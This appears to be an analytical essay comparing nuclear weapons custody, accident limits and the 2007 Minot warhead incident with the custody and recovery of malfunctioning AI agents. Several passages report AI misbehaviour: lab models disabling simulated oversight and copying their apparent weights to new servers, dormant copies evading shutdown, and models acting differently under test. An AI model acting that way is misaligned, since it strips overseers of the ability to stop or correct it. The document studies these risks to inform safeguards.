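# Custody, failsafes and recovery for powerful autonomous systems that malfunction

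## The problem and the nuclear comparison

When a capable autonomous system malfunctions, the people responsible for it need to know who has it, what it will do next and how they can get it back. Since 1945, custodians of nuclear weapons have faced these questions about bombs that burned, fell out of aircraft or sank in the sea. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) now face them about software that plans and acts on its own.

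Most AI safety research deals with the time before anything goes wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) found very little work on what to do once a system has begun to operate outside human control, and the most relevant of it was about a year old. The nuclear record on that subject is much older and more extensive, which is the main reason to compare the two.

### Three kinds of malfunction

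The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. This definition covers at least three situations, and a remedy for one can be useless in another.

A system can fail because a disk dies, a wire shorts, or the software receives an input that nobody foresaw. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls this "pure malfunction". Its example is two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which explained the word "distribute" when users asked what a certain very rare string of letters referred to.

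The control link, the channel through which people observe, command or stop a system, can fail while the system itself is working properly. In aviation, as Stix and colleagues point out, "loss of control" can mean that a remote pilot is unable to command an unmanned aircraft. Even if the aircraft is working perfectly, someone must decide beforehand what it will do if the link fails.

A system can also pursue a goal nobody intended even when every component works, which the field calls misalignment. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nothing in the agent was broken, but it had learned the wrong goal, which led to the same behavior in training as the right one. A more capable system with a wrong goal might give false information, conceal what it was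 doing or resist shutdown.

For large incidents, Gruetzemacher notes that automatic circuit breakers suit an accidental loss of control well, such as a set of trading or resource-allocating agents driving each other into a spiral, because breaking the connection that sustains it ends it. An adversarial system, however, adapts to whatever its operators try. The person on duty may not know which case it is, since an agent that goes silent may have crashed, lost its connection or deliberately cut it.

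Stix and colleagues argue that even if misalignment were solved, pure malfunctions would still happen occasionally, because engineers often don't learn that such a fault is possible until it happens. They sort the outcomes into three degrees: deviations, which do some harm and are fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which includes human extinction and from which recovery is impossible.

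### Where an AI system is

A nuclear weapon is an object in a place. An AI system is harder to point to.

The core of an autonomous system is a model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Developers train a model in stages, first on an enormous body of general material and then on narrower tasks, and save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, as they go. A finished product can have several earlier checkpoints, including some from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

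A model becomes a system when developers combine it with other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. An agent is a model with tools and a task, which acts over many steps without a person ordering each one. An operator who starts one agent may end up with several, because an agent may delegate work to other agents with little or no human oversight, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes in its definition.

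An agent's weights run in a data centre. A company with many customers loads the same weights onto many machines, often at several sites, and each copy serves many users at once. A single copy may also run across multiple processors, servers or even data centres, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The agent's tools and files can be somewhere else again, such as a customer's laptop or a rented server, connected to the model over the internet. Unplugging that laptop stops the tools but leaves the model running for everybody else, and wiping one server leaves the other copies untouched.

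This is why Gruetzemacher would contain a runaway system by targeting what every copy depends on, chiefly data centres, networks and power. Even that may not be enough, since the system could have left dormant copies on scattered devices that restart when the emergency measures end. And if the model is open-weight, meaning anybody may download its weights, nobody can tell who has it.

### Always and never

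After the Second World War, American policymakers chose to rely heavily on nuclear weapons and wanted two assurances about them. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' non-nuclear parts, describes these in *Always/Never*, its announcement of a documentary film of the same name. The weapons must always work if called upon, perhaps after decades in storage, and they must never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent. In *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, a briefing from Sandia's safety assessors, Brewer (2018) specifies that the weapon must always work with the president's authorisation and never work without it.

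A nuclear weapon must never detonate by accident or without authorisation, but must always work when ordered. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since setting a bomb in concrete would prevent accidents and wiring it to one button would make it work nearly every time. They conflict because each barrier against accidental detonation is one more thing that must open when the order comes, and each step towards readiness, such as keeping armed bombers in the air, gives accidents more chances. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan's study of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces, lists what political leaders had demanded of the military. They wanted it to be able to strike at any time, even after absorbing a nuclear attack, without ever having a serious accident or an unauthorised use. Sagan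 concluded that they had asked the commands "to do the impossible".

In practice, safety has tended to give way to military requirements. During the 1980s, weapons designers and safety experts wanted the submarine-launched W-88 warhead to use a type of explosive less likely to go off in an accident. It was heavier and would have reduced either the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry, and the Navy overruled them. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Effort* (Burr, 2014) describes both this dispute and an earlier one, in which two Sandia scientists warned in the 1970s that fire could arm some weapons and met hostility from officers who thought the stockpile safe enough. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whom Burr quotes, judged that control of the most destructive forces had for decades leaned "much more strongly toward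 always", meaning toward weapons that always work when ordered.

Good design can reduce the conflict but not remove it. Brewer recommends that the parts that keep a weapon safe and the parts that make it work have independent causes of failure, so that a fault in the working parts does not also defeat the safety barrier.

People who run AI agents have a similar problem. They want an agent to carry on through network faults and finish the job, but also to stop the moment they tell it to. Here, too, the pressure is mostly toward the first goal. Stix and colleagues expect that operators who start out careful will, for economic reasons, grant their systems more access and permissions over time.

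### Why nuclear weapons

The first reason to compare these systems with nuclear weapons is that nuclear accidents are well documented. The US military uses the term Broken Arrow for an accident that involves a nuclear weapon but creates no risk of war. The Defense Department has reported 32 of them since 1950, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016), and documents declassified over decades have added details. In May 1957, a hydrogen bomb fell through the closed bomb-bay doors of a B-36 near Albuquerque. The crew had stored its plutonium component separately on the aircraft, so no nuclear explosion was possible, but the conventional explosives dug a crater 25 feet wide and killed a cow. The public learned of the accident in the 1980s, when the Air Force released documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

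This record has gaps. Burr notes that the location of a 1958 accident in Morocco was still officially secret in 2014, and that the narrator of Sandia's own film calls the 1966 crash at Palomares, Spain, the first on foreign soil. Still, no AI company has anything like this series of accident files, which also record the engineers' arguments with one another.

Those engineers also had to satisfy both halves of the requirement in real hardware, and they changed the hardware when it failed. Brewer lists four accidents that led to change: Goldsboro, North Carolina (1961); Bunker Hill, Indiana (1964); Palomares, Spain (1966); and Thule, Greenland (1968). After the last two, Sandia set up a department to check its own designers' work, with separate funding and its own reporting line to senior management. In a 2014 conference paper, Brewer offered the resulting method to other fields where failure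 has severe consequences, but warned against claiming that two safeguards are independent without technical evidence.

Another reason for the nuclear comparison is the scale of the possible harm, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites in choosing nuclear precedents over, say, telecommunications standards or chemical weapons treaties. It also cites AI researchers' existing familiarity with nuclear concepts, but acknowledges that no historical analogy fits perfectly.

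Three differences matter most for custody and recovery:

- Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them cheaply, whereas a bomb needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, a contrast that *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) puts at the centre of its account of how AI spreads.
- An agent can act to keep people from stopping it: in laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues report, models disabled simulated oversight, and one copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own weights.
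- AI changes within months, with the length of software task that agents can complete doubling about every seven months between 2019 and the report's publication in February 2026, while a warhead can stay in the stockpile for decades.

Nuclear weapon designers had to guard against thieves, rogue officers and allied pilots, and this worry led to coded locks known as permissive action links. They never had to treat the weapon itself as an adversary, because a bomb has no aims.

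### Doubts about the comparison

On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, gathered more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and policy institutes in Washington to discuss what AI could learn from the nuclear age. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises their verdict on the analogy as "informative and incomplete". Participants observed that states built nuclear weapons and have kept them under tight control, while private firms build AI for commercial ends, so the US government cannot manage AI through secrecy and direct ownership. They also thought that the effects of nuclear use were comparatively well understood, while the risks of AI were uncertain, shifting and spread across civilian life. They warned against treating AI as a replay of the nuclear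 age and expecting a single historical analogy to supply the right institution.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who wrote a background paper for the meeting, objected that "fissile material is not compute". Inspectors can work from a stated quantity of uranium or plutonium that would matter for a weapon. Nobody can name an equivalent quantity of computing power, because data, training methods and model design also matter. Panda also doubted that AI will have a Hiroshima, a single event that makes everyone realise the technology has arrived. But Panda thought some things were worth borrowing, including the vetting of people who handle the weapons and the lesson that the worst nuclear crises arose more from misperception and bad organisation than from the bomb.

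These are mostly objections to copying treaties and agencies, as is much of the wider literature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and grouped them into early governance, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Hatz defends the comparison even where the two fields differ, partly because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself instructive. The analogy can hardly fail that test, since it counts as useful whether or not it fits. It is more useful when someone specifies where it doesn't fit. For example, Hatz notes, drawing on work on controlling AI chips, that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

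*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* raises a more awkward objection for engineers. The essay is by an AI alignment researcher whose former colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles. Those colleagues knew exactly what their device had to do and in what conditions. They modeled how its performance depended on the tolerances of each component, then tested it to find out where the models were wrong. By contrast, nobody can write down what an AI that founds and runs a company should do on a given day, and its value comes from doing things nobody had thought of.

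The essay argues that engineers cannot avoid the specification problem by listing only what the AI must *not* do, because they lack the understanding needed to specify even "don't break the law". On its account, a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and if it could reliably follow their spirit, the list would be unnecessary. One reader countered that accident-prevention methods from industry need only a careful account of the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. Another suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, and the author replied that a car that performs perfectly on a warm, dry indoor track may still fail at speed in cold rain.

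The objection is strongest for the third kind of malfunction, where the system works but its goal is wrong. The "never" requirement for a bomb covers a few physical events whose causes engineers understand well, and no comparable list exists for the conduct of a general-purpose agent. The objection is much weaker for questions such as how many copies of the weights exist, who may start one, or what an agent should do when its connection drops, because people can write those requirements down and test them. The essay does not reject the engineering methods, and calls them "the bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time, in conditions no test can reproduce.

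## Setting the requirement in numbers

No barrier is perfect, so engineers need to know how rare an accident must be. In February 1959 Sandia finished a secret survey of how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident. Carl Carlson, the physicist who apparently drafted it, concluded that a weapon kept ready for war could not be absolutely safe, and that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, included the declassified survey in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

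Percentages had started to matter because the weapons' design had changed. Crews used to keep a bomb's nuclear material separate until shortly before use, as on the B-36 near Albuquerque. From the late 1950s manufacturers sealed the material inside, which made the weapons easier to maintain and quicker to use. After that, only switches and similar devices, which fail at some rate, prevented an accident from causing a nuclear explosion.

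In 1955 the Army had tried to set an acceptable rate of accidental nuclear explosions by comparing them with natural disasters. Its analysts took the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years, matched each to a nuclear explosion that would do similar damage, and inferred that since the country had survived the disasters, it could survive accidental explosions equally often. *A Study on Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*, a 1957 report from the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, discussed the resulting limits. For weapons above 10 megatons, the limit was one accidental detonation in 100,000 years. For weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons it was one in 125 years, and for the smallest class, one in 20 years. Together, the limits for all six size classes would permit an accidental nuclear explosion about every 17 years.

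Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, worked out how the analysts had probably arrived at these figures. The area that an explosion destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb ten times as powerful should go off about 4.6 times less often, and the limits come close to that pattern. The starting point makes less sense, and Hellman suspected sloppy work. By Hellman's estimate, natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year. To match that average rate, one explosion in 100,000 years would have to kill 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time.

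The 1957 report raised a different doubt. It suggested that people tend to accept an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists for a nuclear accident.

### One in a billion, one in a million

By the late 1960s, several agencies were stating odds for the same weapons but defining those odds differently. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how some analysts assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. A figure could refer to one weapon or to all of them, and to one year or to a weapon's whole life.

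The difference was not academic. A typical requirement of the time allowed a one-in-a-million chance of premature detonation. Sandia's designers meant one in a million per accident. But anyone who took it to mean one in a million per weapon could multiply by a stockpile of 10,000 and get a national risk of one in 100, which no politician would have accepted. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, settled the matter in a letter with two limits:

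- In normal environments, meaning the storage and operating conditions that a weapon should survive in full working order, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.

American designers still work to these limits. Four decades later, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) quotes Department of Energy requirements that use nearly the same words. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) also defines the event as a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

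The limits cover only component malfunctions that occur before the weapon receives the signal that begins to arm it. They do not cover a crew member arming a bomb by mistake or on purpose. Carlson had made the same exclusion in 1959 when rating the chance of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million.

Another standard from the same period covered the whole arsenal. According to a 1987 Sandia history that the National Security Archive summarises, it limited the annual risk of an accidental detonation to one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. For 10,000 weapons, that is one in ten billion per weapon per year, or three in a billion over a 30-year service life. Walske's lifetime limit of one in a billion per weapon is therefore about three times stricter than the arsenal standard.

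There is no such margin for accidents. The 32 accidents on the Defense Department's list happened between 1950 and 1980, about one a year. If each carries a one-in-a-million risk, one accident a year is already the most the arsenal's standard allows. With more accidents, the arsenal could exceed its standard even if every weapon met its own design limit.

### What 32 accidents can prove

None of the 32 accidents produced a nuclear detonation, but this is very weak evidence that the risk was within a limit of one in a million.

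Suppose every accident carries the same chance *p* of a nuclear detonation. The chance of 32 accidents without a detonation is then (1 − *p*)³², which is 5% if *p* is 8.9%. So we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 9% per accident, but we can't rule out 5%, 1% or one in a thousand. The target is about 90,000 times lower than the 9% bound.

When there have been no failures, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To show from experience alone that the risk of detonation in an accident is below one in a million, the United States would need about three million accidents without a detonation, which would take about three million years at one accident a year.

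The 9% upper bound is too low because it counts accidents that could not have led to a nuclear explosion. The journalist Eric Schlosser points out in *Command and Control*, his history of nuclear weapon accidents, that this was true of 16 of the 32. Some of the bombs were not fully assembled, and others had no nuclear material in them. The official summaries that Reese compiled in *DoD nuclear mishaps* for a military medical course support this count. Counting only the other 16 accidents raises the upper bound to about 17%.

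The list also omits details. For an accident in the Atlantic in the spring of 1968, Reese says only that the details remain classified. For diplomatic reasons, the list names no overseas locations except Palomares and Thule. Official versions also disagree on how many weapons burned at Bunker Hill in 1964. Reese reports one, while the Defense Department text that Donnell reproduces lists five.

In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Schlosser calls the figure of 32 "completely arbitrary". The list does not include a January 1961 accident at Lakenheath, in England, in which a fighter on alert dropped its fuel tanks on the runway and the fire engulfed the hydrogen bomb underneath the plane. Firefighters put the fire out before the bomb's conventional explosives detonated, and the American and British governments denied that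 the accident had happened. Schlosser also obtained a declassified document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967. Many were trivial. But two of Sandia's leading safety engineers had never seen the document until Schlosser showed it to them, although Carlson had recommended in 1959 that the Pentagon report every accident and incident to the civilian agency responsible for the weapons.

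The Pentagon's definition of an accident sorts events by what visibly happened, not by how close they came to a detonation. On Schlosser's reading, it would exclude a lightning strike on a nuclear missile, even though that could be far more dangerous than dropping a bomb with no nuclear material in it into the sea. Schlosser grants that the definition is broad in some respects, since it covers the loss of weapons without nuclear material, which a department that wanted only to look good could have left out.

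Even a complete list would not provide enough data to show that the target was met. If all 1,000 events were fair trials, the upper bound would still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 times the target. The longer list also makes the arsenal standard harder to meet, since 1,000 events in under ten years is about 100 a year. If only one in ten of them exposed a weapon to something like a fire or a crash, weapons that exactly met the one-in-a-million limit would have given the arsenal a yearly risk of one in 100,000, ten times what the standard allowed.

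### Nobody could do the calculation

Like experience, analysis could not show that the weapons met the limits. In the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers formally reviewed the stockpile and found that, for every weapon, there were abnormal environments in which they could not predict the threshold for a nuclear detonation. They could not even show analytically "how 'unsafe' a weapon was", in the words of the Sandia history that the National Security Archive published.

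Earlier safety claims rested on guesses about how damaged hardware would behave. Engineers had assumed, for example, that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and leave the weapon inoperable. When Sandia's safety group burned and crushed components, it found that they behaved unpredictably and that some conducted electricity after failing instead of blocking it.

In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed to be retired or refitted. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly responded by delaying, as the National Security Archive (2022) recounts in its introduction to a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety manager.

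Senior officials decided that because no accidental detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually as better weapons arrived. The accident record cannot support that inference. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who during the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster compared such reasoning to that of a Russian roulette player who takes comfort from surviving the first shot. Sandia's engineers then identified four weapons whose risk of nuclear detonation needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons still worried the engineers in the 1980s. Stevens later wrote that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

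More testing would not have solved the problem either. Donnell gives three reasons why nobody can "test-in" safety: destructive tests cost too much, many of them need facilities that do not exist, and no number of tests would cover every possible accident. Wolfgang estimates that verifying a one-in-a-million failure rate for a device would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factories would ever make for the weapons, and the simple rule above puts the number at three million.

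Sandia instead divided the problem. If a weapon has two safety subsystems that fail independently, each once in a thousand accidents, both will fail together once in a million accidents. With three such subsystems, all will fail together once in a billion. About 3,000 tests without a failure can show that a subsystem fails no more than once in a thousand accidents, and that many tests would be expensive but imaginable.

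This reasoning holds only if the two subsystems fail independently. Suppose one accident in 10,000 involves a fire hot enough to defeat both at once. The risk per accident is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, and separate tests of each subsystem could have missed it. Weaver adds that independence gets harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

The "one in a million" figure therefore comes from an argument about physics and independence, not from measurement, and is only as reliable as that argument. Setting it was still useful, because a designer who has to meet it knows at once not to rely on a single switch, which was all that had prevented a detonation at Goldsboro in 1961.

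### Numbers for AI

Civilian industries use similar figures. In 1986 American regulators set a benchmark for nuclear reactors of fewer than one large radioactive release per million years of operation, and aviation engineers aim for a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the safety of critical software, compared this use of numerical targets with the AI industry's practice. Leading AI companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would identify and limit severe risks from their models.

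In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) found that the Seoul commitments focused on existential risks, and in particular on malicious users of future systems. They could not see how these hazards had been selected, and they thought the selection too narrow. A fault that does little harm in one conversation may be intolerable across a vast number of them, even without a malicious user. They wanted companies and governments to define "catastrophic" and "existential" carefully, and to say more about which risks are tolerable and to whom.

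A usable limit specifies an event, the conditions under which it counts, and a unit. The limit in Walske's letter, "nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT, in an accident, per exposure", has all three. "Catastrophic harm" has none, and adding a probability would not help much. Choosing the wrong event can be worse than failing to meet the number. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern airliner has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose requirements did not properly address the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

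One proposal for AI does set a number. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want nuclear-armed states that put AI into their command systems to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, and suggest one in 10 million a year. Confirming this by observation would take 30 million years without an accidental launch, so they would estimate the probability with an event tree. An analyst starts with a fault, such as an AI system reporting incoming missiles where there are none. The analyst then estimates the chance that backup systems fail to correct the error and the chance that the operators also miss it, and multiplies the probabilities.

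This calculation uses the same multiplication as Sandia's and has the same weakness. If operators have learned to trust the AI, or the backup system draws on the same bad data, the two checks will tend to fail together. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational factors poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with any confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because a promise to keep a human in the loop sets no limit on the risk.

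Testing looks more promising for an ordinary AI agent than it did for bombs, because runs are cheap and a company can do a great many of them. Suppose a company gives 1,000 copies of one model one task each per day for 1,000 days, and sees no serious failure in those million runs. If the runs are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious failure is below three in a million.

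That is a far better result than the nuclear record offers, but it would not satisfy a bomb designer. A service that handled 10 million runs a day could have up to 30 serious failures daily and stay within the bound. The bound also assumes that the company would have noticed every failure. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to six in a million. The bound covers only the kind of work that the company tried. Unlike a bomb, a model that can tell a test from real work may behave differently when it is being tested.

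The bigger problem is that the trials are not independent, because the 1,000 copies share the same weights and therefore every flaw in them. Suppose a flaw causes failures only when something in the surroundings changes for all copies at once, such as an update to a tool they all use. The company then has 1,000 separate trials, one for each day, rather than a million. The 95% upper bound on the chance that all 1,000 copies fail together on a given day is 0.3%, or about one such day a year.

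An average failure rate can hide whether failures are linked. If each copy fails once in a million days, 1,000 copies will average one failure per 1,000 days either way. If the failures are independent, the operator deals with one broken agent every few years, but if they share a trigger, all 1,000 break at once after a very long time without any failures. A recovery plan made for single failures would be nearly useless when every agent fails together. Agents may also influence each other directly, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in 2026 by exchanging messages.

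The four bombs that burned at Thule raise the same difficulty on a small scale. They went through a single crash and fire, so it would be wrong to count them as four independent pieces of evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby are wary of assuming that two systems fail independently, even when separate teams build them for the same job. They say the second system probably makes the whole safer, but it is very hard to show by how much. They also expect little from testing a model from the outside, by random trials or by hiring people to attack it, which they say gives "very low confidence". They would rather put a separate guard around the AI, a component that is simple enough for engineers to understand fully and that checks what the AI does while it is running. Checking a result is often easier than producing it, so a guard can have a requirement that people can verify.

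## Custody: what exists, where it is and who answers for it

A limit on accidents per weapon, or failures per run, is of little use unless you know how many weapons or running copies there are. Custody, meaning possession that somebody has to answer for, provides that knowledge. A custodian keeps an inventory of what exists and where it is. Each item has a named holder, and only certain people may access it. When it changes hands, someone checks that it matches the paperwork. If the count is wrong, an alarm goes off while there is still time to act.

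Most custody work is clerical. In August 2007 the US Air Force had written checklists, guarded storage and an accurate computer record, but it still unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads across the country.

### From civilian to military hands

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American nuclear stockpile to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed services wanted to hold the weapons they might have to use, but President Truman refused in 1948. According to the defence secretary, James Forrestal, Truman did not want some dashing lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one.

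With the early bombs, the Commission could keep the nuclear cores while the military kept everything else, so that neither could cause a nuclear explosion alone. Truman began to end this division in 1951, during the Korean War, when he released nine cores to the Air Force. Eisenhower released many more weapons over the following decade, and once manufacturers sealed the nuclear material inside the bomb, the Commission could no longer hold it separately. By 1967 the Defense Department had custody of all finished weapons. Civilian control over their use then depended on orders and, increasingly, on coded locks.

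Within the military, the main control on access to nuclear weapons is the two-person rule. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is near a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Air Force calls the area around a weapon a no-lone zone. One member of the team admits people through a single entrance and keeps count of those inside.

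The rule means a thief or saboteur needs an accomplice. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because two people who believe the same false thing will not correct each other.

### Minot to Barksdale

In 2007 the Air Force was retiring a type of nuclear cruise missile. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota replaced the warheads with inert payloads, and B-52 bombers carried the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Each bomber carried six missiles on a pylon under each wing. The Air Force's inquiry, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (Raaberg, 2007), notes that moving the missiles by air would take eight months instead of 24 by road and save $1.6 million.

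The flight of 30 August was due to take pylons G2203 and G2377. About two weeks earlier, someone in the maintenance section had substituted G2358 for G2203 because some of its parts were closer to expiring. Workers prepared G2358 correctly. But nobody updated the slides that a junior airman produced for the supervisors' meetings, and the supervisors worked from those slides instead of the signed weekly schedule. They listed G2203, which still held its six warheads, again in the next week's schedule.

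A team went to collect the pylons on the morning of 29 August. Missiles with different payloads look identical from outside, so the first two people into a shelter are supposed to shine a flashlight through a small window in each missile and read the label. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) gives about 45 minutes as the proper time for this check. According to the security log, pylon G2203 was out of its shelter in 22 minutes, although there were five pylons to inspect. One of the tow drivers saw nobody checking it or carrying a flashlight. G2203 also lacked the paper signs that the other pylon had on each side to mark it as ready to ferry.

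One person, the chief of the maintenance bay, objected. While the team was still at the shelters, she told an assistant supervisor that G2203 had never been through her shop and was not ready. He checked a schedule on a shared drive and couldn't find G2203 on it. When he phoned the team, one of them told him that he had the wrong schedule and that G2203 was on the white board. He found another schedule that matched the board, let the move go ahead and never called her back. A supervisor had copied the white board from notes taken at a meeting that used the faulty slides, so it was not an independent check.

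The base's munitions control centre also had to approve the move. Its tracking program correctly showed warheads on G2203, but the controller gave permission without opening the program. He testified that he had not been trained to do so, and his supervisor admitted never providing the training.

The loaded bomber stood on the flight line overnight. In the morning its radar navigator was supposed to check all 12 missiles but checked only one, on the pylon with the inert payloads. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007), the B-52 took off at 8:40 and landed at 11:23. A crew at Barksdale unloaded the missiles that evening, inspected them properly and found the warheads.

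Six nuclear warheads left their shelter at Minot Air Force Base about 35 hours before anyone discovered the error, according to the official clock times. Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said at a hearing published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) that nobody had missed them "for over 36 hours". Nobody at Minot noticed they were gone. People doing a routine check at Barksdale Air Force Base, where the warheads had been flown, found them.

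Air Force officers insisted publicly that the weapons had always been secure. But when Levin asked whether Minot had provided the extra guards required for a nuclear-armed aircraft on the flight line, he was told it had not. The crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they could have jettisoned them without knowing they were nuclear.

### Why five checks failed together

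The Air Force counted five broken procedures. Raaberg told the senators that about ten people had broken them, and that another 10 to 15 had been involved in the scheduling errors. The five checks did not fail independently, because everybody believed the missiles were empty and could assume that somebody else had looked. If each check had failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail together once in 100,000 moves.

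The rules had also been wearing away for years, as the Defense Science Board found:

- Crews had once surrounded inert pylons with placards and orange cones. By 2007 Minot was down to sheets of ordinary paper.
- Crews had begun to hitch up the trailer while the inspection was still going on, to save time.
- Some of them didn't think that "verify" in the checklist meant physically looking.
- Each new holder had once checked the serial numbers and signed for the weapons. The Air Force kept this for the warheads of land-based missiles but dropped it for bomber weapons, on the grounds that bomber weapons never left the base. That was reasonable until bombers started ferrying missiles to Louisiana.

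Raaberg found a 1978 form for transferring custody of aircraft weapons, still available on the Air Force's website, but knew of nobody who used it.

Inspectors had missed most of this. Raaberg reviewed 12 major inspections of the Minot bomber wing since 1996 and saw no sign of a decline. Yet in June 2007 a two-person crew had failed a surprise test on this same procedure for opening a shelter and checking missiles. A sergeant from that crew was on the team on 29 August.

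At the press briefing, Major General Richard Newton called the flight an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen. The Defense Science Board thought the problems had built up over more than a decade, as nuclear work lost standing after the Cold War. The Board's explanation is more convincing, because carelessness on one morning does not explain why the practice of signing for handovers had disappeared.

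The Air Force relieved three senior commanders and temporarily withdrew 90 people's clearance for nuclear duties. The Board called for a signature and a serial-number check at every handover, the wing commander's approval for any move out of the storage area, and separate storage for live and inert missiles. Three reviews produced 132 recommendations, and the Air Force had completed about a quarter of them by the hearing in February 2008. According to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, the Air Force's civilian head and its chief of staff both resigned that June after this and other incidents, and in October the service announced a new Global Strike Command to control all its nuclear forces. About three years later, another review found progress but also serious remaining problems. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that this review recommended fewer inspections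 of bomber and missile units.

The Air Force also recounted every warhead it held and found no other discrepancy. In March 2008, the Pentagon discovered another accountability failure, in which the Air Force had mistakenly shipped classified missile components. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force failure to maintain nuclear weapons accountability* dates this failure to late 2006. Even a perfect warhead count could not have revealed it, because such a count would not include missile components.

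### What there is to hold in AI

An AI developer has more kinds of things to track, and only the chips are physical objects. Weights and checkpoints are files, and running copies are processes that may last for months or minutes. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a person or an agent start a copy, open a file or use a tool.

Software makes some of this work easier than it was at Minot. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a file's contents, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, so checking a checkpoint's identity takes very little judgment and no visual inspection. At Minot, the controller could approve a move without opening the tracking program. A developer can make the register compulsory by having the data centre's launch system block any weights that are not on it. Software can likewise block any export of weights that two people have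 not approved.

An inventory of models is hard to keep because training runs continually produce checkpoints and engineers copy them for tests. A checkpoint from before safety training can have the same size and format as the finished model, so one can be mistaken for the other. Credentials add a further difficulty because anyone who obtains one can act as its holder. An agent often needs several to do its job, so the person named as the holder may not know what the agent is doing with them.

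Then there is the question of who might try to take the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional attackers looking for an easy opportunity.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The routine operations of the most capable states' cyber agencies.
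5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

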